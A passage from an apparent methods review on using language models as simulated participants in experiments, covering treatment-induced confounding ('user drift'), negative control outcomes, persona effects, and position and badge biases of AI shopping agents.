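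A study could test the second stage directly by giving clients the same finished work, such as a translation or a logo, under a randomly chosen man's or woman's name and asking for a star rating. Deschamps and colleagues' platform could also compare the 348 recruiters' ratings of invented women with their later contacts, hires and reviews, since it holds records of all four for the same recruiters.

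## Simulated people in place of real ones

Deschamps and colleagues collected 25 ratings from each of 348 recruiters. A language model can play a recruiter as often as a researcher likes. The researcher gives it a description of a client and a freelancer's profile, then asks whether the client would hire the freelancer. Models can also play customers, survey respondents or workers. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), for example, they play workers in an invented labour market, where those with jobs answer each round with one word: Resist, Migrate, Upgrade or Exit.

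Simulation seems to remove confounding because the researcher sets every condition. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes treatment in the artificial sample as random "by construction". Simulation also seems to allow a comparison that is impossible with people. A recruiter who has just rated a man's profile cannot rate the same profile under a woman's name as if for the first time, so experiments with real recruiters compare averages over many ratings. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that a simulated recruiter can start afresh from the same description each time.

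But the researcher controls only the text. The model fills in the rest of the simulated person, and may do so differently in each condition.

### A price that changes the shopper

Gui and Toubia tested this with grocery prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first released in 2023). They chose 40 products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to play a customer who sees a product at one of those prices, and to fill in facts that the price should not affect.

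When the stated price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible for a real shop, where expensive drinks are often sold next to other expensive drinks. But they are confounders in an experiment on price, because the customer's past purchases and the competing products should stay the same when the price changes.

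Gui and Toubia then asked the model 50 times for each product and price whether the customer would buy, and asked 1,000 Americans the same question. Among the Americans, the share who would buy fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated share rose at first and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. The invented expiry dates may be one reason, since a shopper might avoid a very cheap product that is about to expire.

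Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) got the same curve from the larger GPT-4o in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. The model's written reasoning described a price of zero as a probable mistake and gave that as the reason not to buy.

### The wrong population

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a formal account of the problem, which they call user drift. Let A be the treatment, for example a woman's name (1) or a man's name (0) on a freelancer's profile. L is what the researcher states about the client, X is everything that is true of the client, stated or not, and Y is whether the client hires. In a real experiment,

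average outcome under treatment a = sum over x of (average Y when A = a and X = x) × P(X = x | L)

The last term is the share of clients with trait x among all those who fit the description. It does not contain A, because the name on a profile cannot change who is reading it. A simulation instead gives

average outcome under treatment a = sum over x of (average Y when A = a and X = x) × P(X = x | A = a, L)

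Language models learn mostly from records of ordinary life, in which the kind of person someone is affects what happens to them. Given a description and a treatment, a model therefore simulates the sort of person who would normally be in that situation, so the mix of simulated clients depends on the treatment.

Suppose half the clients on a marketplace are large companies, which hire 60% of the developers they consider, and half are small firms, which hire 20%. None of them cares about gender. The researcher's description says only that the client needs a developer. In a real experiment, the hiring rate is the same for both names:

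0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

If the model has learned to associate female developers with small firms, it might simulate 60% of the clients viewing a man's profile as coming from large companies, but only 40% of those viewing a woman's.

man's name: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

woman's name: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

The simulation shows an 8-point penalty for women, although no client, real or simulated, treats women differently. The omitted-variable formula from the first section gives the same figure. A large company raises the hiring rate by 40 points, and women's share of large companies is 20 points lower than men's, so the estimated gender effect is 0 + 0.40 × (−0.20) = −0.08.

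Drift can also hide discrimination. If every client were 8 percentage points less likely to hire a woman, but the model instead associated women with large companies, so that large companies made up 60% of the women's clients and 40% of the men's, both names would be hired 36% of the time.

### Asking questions the treatment cannot affect

Researchers cannot observe everything about a simulated person, but they can ask the model about particular traits. Lin and colleagues do this with negative control outcomes, a tool from epidemiology. A negative control outcome is a variable that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can, such as the simulated person's race. If the model's answers about this variable differ between the two conditions, the model has simulated different people in each.

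They measure the difference with the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

TVD = ½ × sum over z of |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

The total variation distance is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they share no answers. In the marketplace example, asking the simulated clients about the size of their company would give a distance of ½ × (|0.4 − 0.6| + |0.6 − 0.4|) = 0.2.

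The distance is rarely zero, even without drift. If a simulated person is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, two batches of 30 answers would differ by about 0.10 on average by chance, and two batches of five by about 0.25. Lin and colleagues used 30 answers per person for most models but only five for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so a moderate distance for Gemini is weak evidence of drift.

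The choice of question matters too, because a question that has little to do with the confounder will miss the drift, while one whose answer the treatment can affect will falsely indicate drift.

### Adding traits to the description

The remedy is to describe the person in more detail. After each round, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people in both conditions for further traits, such as income. For each person, they pick one answer at random from either condition and add it to the description in both. In the marketplace example, this would set the company's size before the model sees the name, with half the clients large and half small, and both hiring rates would return to 40%.

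They tried this on six models in three settings. Each simulated person started with only an age and a sex, taken from real survey respondents or reviewers. In the first setting, the person read a statement for or against making border security a priority and answered a question about illegal immigration. In the other two, the person discussed a book or a film with an AI assistant instructed to praise or disparage it, and said how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers added two traits at a time, beginning with general ones such as region and income. Later they added answers to questions written for the setting, such as whether the person reads reviews before choosing a book.

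| Setting | Drift before adding traits | Effect of adding traits |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration survey | Similar in most models, largest in the small Gemma-3-4B | Drift fell overall, but first rose in several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3 |
| Books | Present, but its size varied widely | Clear fall for Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B |
| Films | Very little in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B | Clear fall for Gemma-4-31B and both versions of Qwen3 |

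For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, the remedy did little in the book and film settings. In the survey, drift first rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, the traits simulated people usually get. Adding religion and the targeted questions then reduced drift. The early rise is not so surprising, because adjusting for only some confounders can also increase bias in ordinary data.

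Some of the survey's negative controls are questionable. They include the person's party and their views on terrorism and gun violence. A real person who has just read a statement about border security might well rate terrorism as more urgent, so some of the measured drift could be an ordinary effect of the statement.

More capable models may drift more. Gemma-4-31B was the best at remembering the traits in its description, while GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the two that barely drifted in the film setting, were the worst at this. Lin and colleagues suggest that a capable model is better at inferring what sort of person would be in a given conversation. Six models are too few to establish this, but if it is right, newer models alone will not solve the problem.

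### The cost of a fuller description

The estimated effects of the treatments changed during the first few rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that drift had distorted the early estimates. Another possible explanation is that adding a trait to a description also leads the model to treat the trait as important. Their experiment cannot rule this out because it has no human results to compare with.

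When Gui and Toubia told the model that a competing drink cost $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the price of the other brand. With human data, a researcher controls for a variable after people have decided, so the control cannot affect their decisions, but in a simulation the control is part of what the simulated person reads before deciding.

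They also measured the trade-off using the answers of real people whose traits were known from earlier surveys. They described these people to the model in increasing detail and compared the simulated share of buyers with the real share at each price.

| Traits in the description | Last trait added | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographic traits only | 22.5 |
| 15 | How easily the person spends money | 9.7 |
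| 17 | Impatience | 9.9 |
| 18 | Risk aversion | 14.1 |
| 21 | Skill with numbers | 17.1 |
| 25 | Concern for the environment | 20.3 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 19.3 |

Adding one relevant trait more than halved the error, but adding the next ten reversed most of that reduction. Gui and Toubia added the traits in a single order, so the table cannot show whether the error rose because of the number of traits or because of particular ones, such as risk aversion. Either way, a longer description did not reliably reduce the error.

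In a study of gender bias, the overweighting could produce the result. To hold constant how much a client values diversity, a researcher might state it in the description. The simulated client might then choose women far more often than a real client with the same opinion, who has a deadline and is thinking mostly about the project.

Stating that a simulated person has no preference does not work well either. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated person's attitude to risk or time and checked whether unrelated choices changed, such as the colour of a phone case. The choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 invented scenarios when the description gave a definite preference on the unrelated matter, but in 38% to 76%, depending on the model, when it said that the person had no preference. The models could usually report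 that the person was neutral.

These shifts in unrelated choices matter for marketplaces because real clients are indifferent to many things. The researchers tried to remove the unwanted influence by blocking five models from attending to the description of the person's attitude while processing the options. The shifts in unrelated choices fell by about 80%, but the attitude also lost about 97% of its effect on the choices it was supposed to change.

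### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia trace the confounding to an ambiguous question. "The product is priced at $4" can mean that someone set the price at $4 as a test, or that it happens to be $4 in this shop. The two readings have different answers, so a model that answers one correctly will get the other wrong, however capable it is. They therefore recommend telling the model that the price was chosen at random and from what range. Researchers usually hide this from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the expected answer.

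Every GPT model tested became more accurate, by 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53 percentage points to 40. Training it first on the human answers brought the error down to 13 points, and to 11 when both the training and the test questions described the experiment.

However, their two sets of instructions also gave the model different roles, a customer in the first and an expert in predicting customers in the second, so the change of role could explain part of the improvement. Kong and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they added only a short description of the study and kept the rest of the instructions the same. That addition alone made GPT-4o's curve fall steadily, from almost 100% buying at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest.

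The method does not always work. Ren and colleagues asked simulated investors to choose between a stable fund and a volatile one, and told the model that the funds' brochure colours were random and that the investor had no colour preference. The label on the volatile fund's brochure should therefore have made no difference, but risk-loving investors chose that fund 95 points more often than cautious ones when the label was vivid and 69.5 points more often when it was muted. Three of the five models produced this gap between labels, and the other two had almost none.

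Disclosing the study design to the model is also riskier when the treatment is gender. A model told that a study randomises men's and women's names can infer what the study is about, and may answer as a fair-minded client should.

Even when a simulation is accurate on average, small errors can cause a large bias if they are correlated with the variable under study, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains. If simulated clients hire men 2 percentage points too often and women 2 points too rarely, these small errors add 4 points to the gender gap, about twice the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* reports that the effects models predict for social science experiments correlate strongly with the real ones but are systematically too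 large. It recommends using simulations for rough comparisons, such as deciding which treatments to try on people.

### Simulating a recruiter and auditing a model

None of this invalidates the audits of language models in the earlier sections. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini score freelancers to find out what Gemini would do. If it had inferred from a woman's name that she had less experience and lowered her score, that would have been a finding about a model that could affect real women's work. But if a researcher used the same score to predict a human recruiter's opinion, the inference would be an error unless human recruiters made it too.

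Human readers also draw conclusions about the freelancer from the name, which is the problem of information equivalence that Dafoe and colleagues described. But changing the name on the profile does not change a human recruiter's own budget, employer or past, while it can change a simulated recruiter's.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) writes that a claim about how a model behaves requires reliable measurement. This is hard to achieve: in one study he cites, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral choices. A claim about people requires the same evidence, plus a match with human data that holds when the wording and the comparison group change.

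In Zheng and Shan's experiment, the model only wrote the profiles, so there was no simulated chooser whose behavior could drift. The model could still have written women's profiles differently from men's, but the researchers checked every profile by hand, which limits that risk.

### An artificial shop with AI buyers

Companies now sell AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf, so the agents' choices are worth measuring for their own sake. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight versions of one product, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied each item's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. They created 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product and told each model to buy one item for a customer with no particular requirements.

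In a real shop, an "Overall Pick" badge usually goes to a product that already sells well, so the effect of the badge cannot be separated from the quality of the product in sales records. Here the researchers assigned the badge at random. They fitted a conditional logit model, in which each feature multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by e^coefficient. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the badge has a coefficient of 1.060. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and the badge raises them to 0.111 × e^1.060 = 0.32, a chance of 24.3%. The table gives the new chance for a product that started at 10%.

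| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

Moving a product up a row had about the same effect on Claude's and GPT-4.1's choices as halving its price. The models also favoured different columns, and telling them to ignore position did not remove the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model went from slightly preferring the bottom row to clearly preferring the top one, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The results of such an audit therefore apply to one version of a model.

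The instructions did not say who the customer was, so a model might have assumed a richer one when the prices on the page were higher. The result would still correctly measure what the agent buys, because the agent would do the same for a real customer who gave no details, but it would have the same fault as the grocery simulation if used to measure how people shop. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, but they compared their results with published studies and found that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to people's. Because the models differed so much from one another, however, the researchers infer that most or all of them must differ substantially from people in how strongly they respond to a product's features.

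The products had no gender, but the design would work equally well with freelancers' profiles and random names. Position and timing could still affect the choices of an agent that ignores names. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants chose among businesses that sent offers, and picked the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. If women on a freelance site replied to clients a little later than men, perhaps because they had less free time during the day, an assistant like that would hire fewer of them without using gender.
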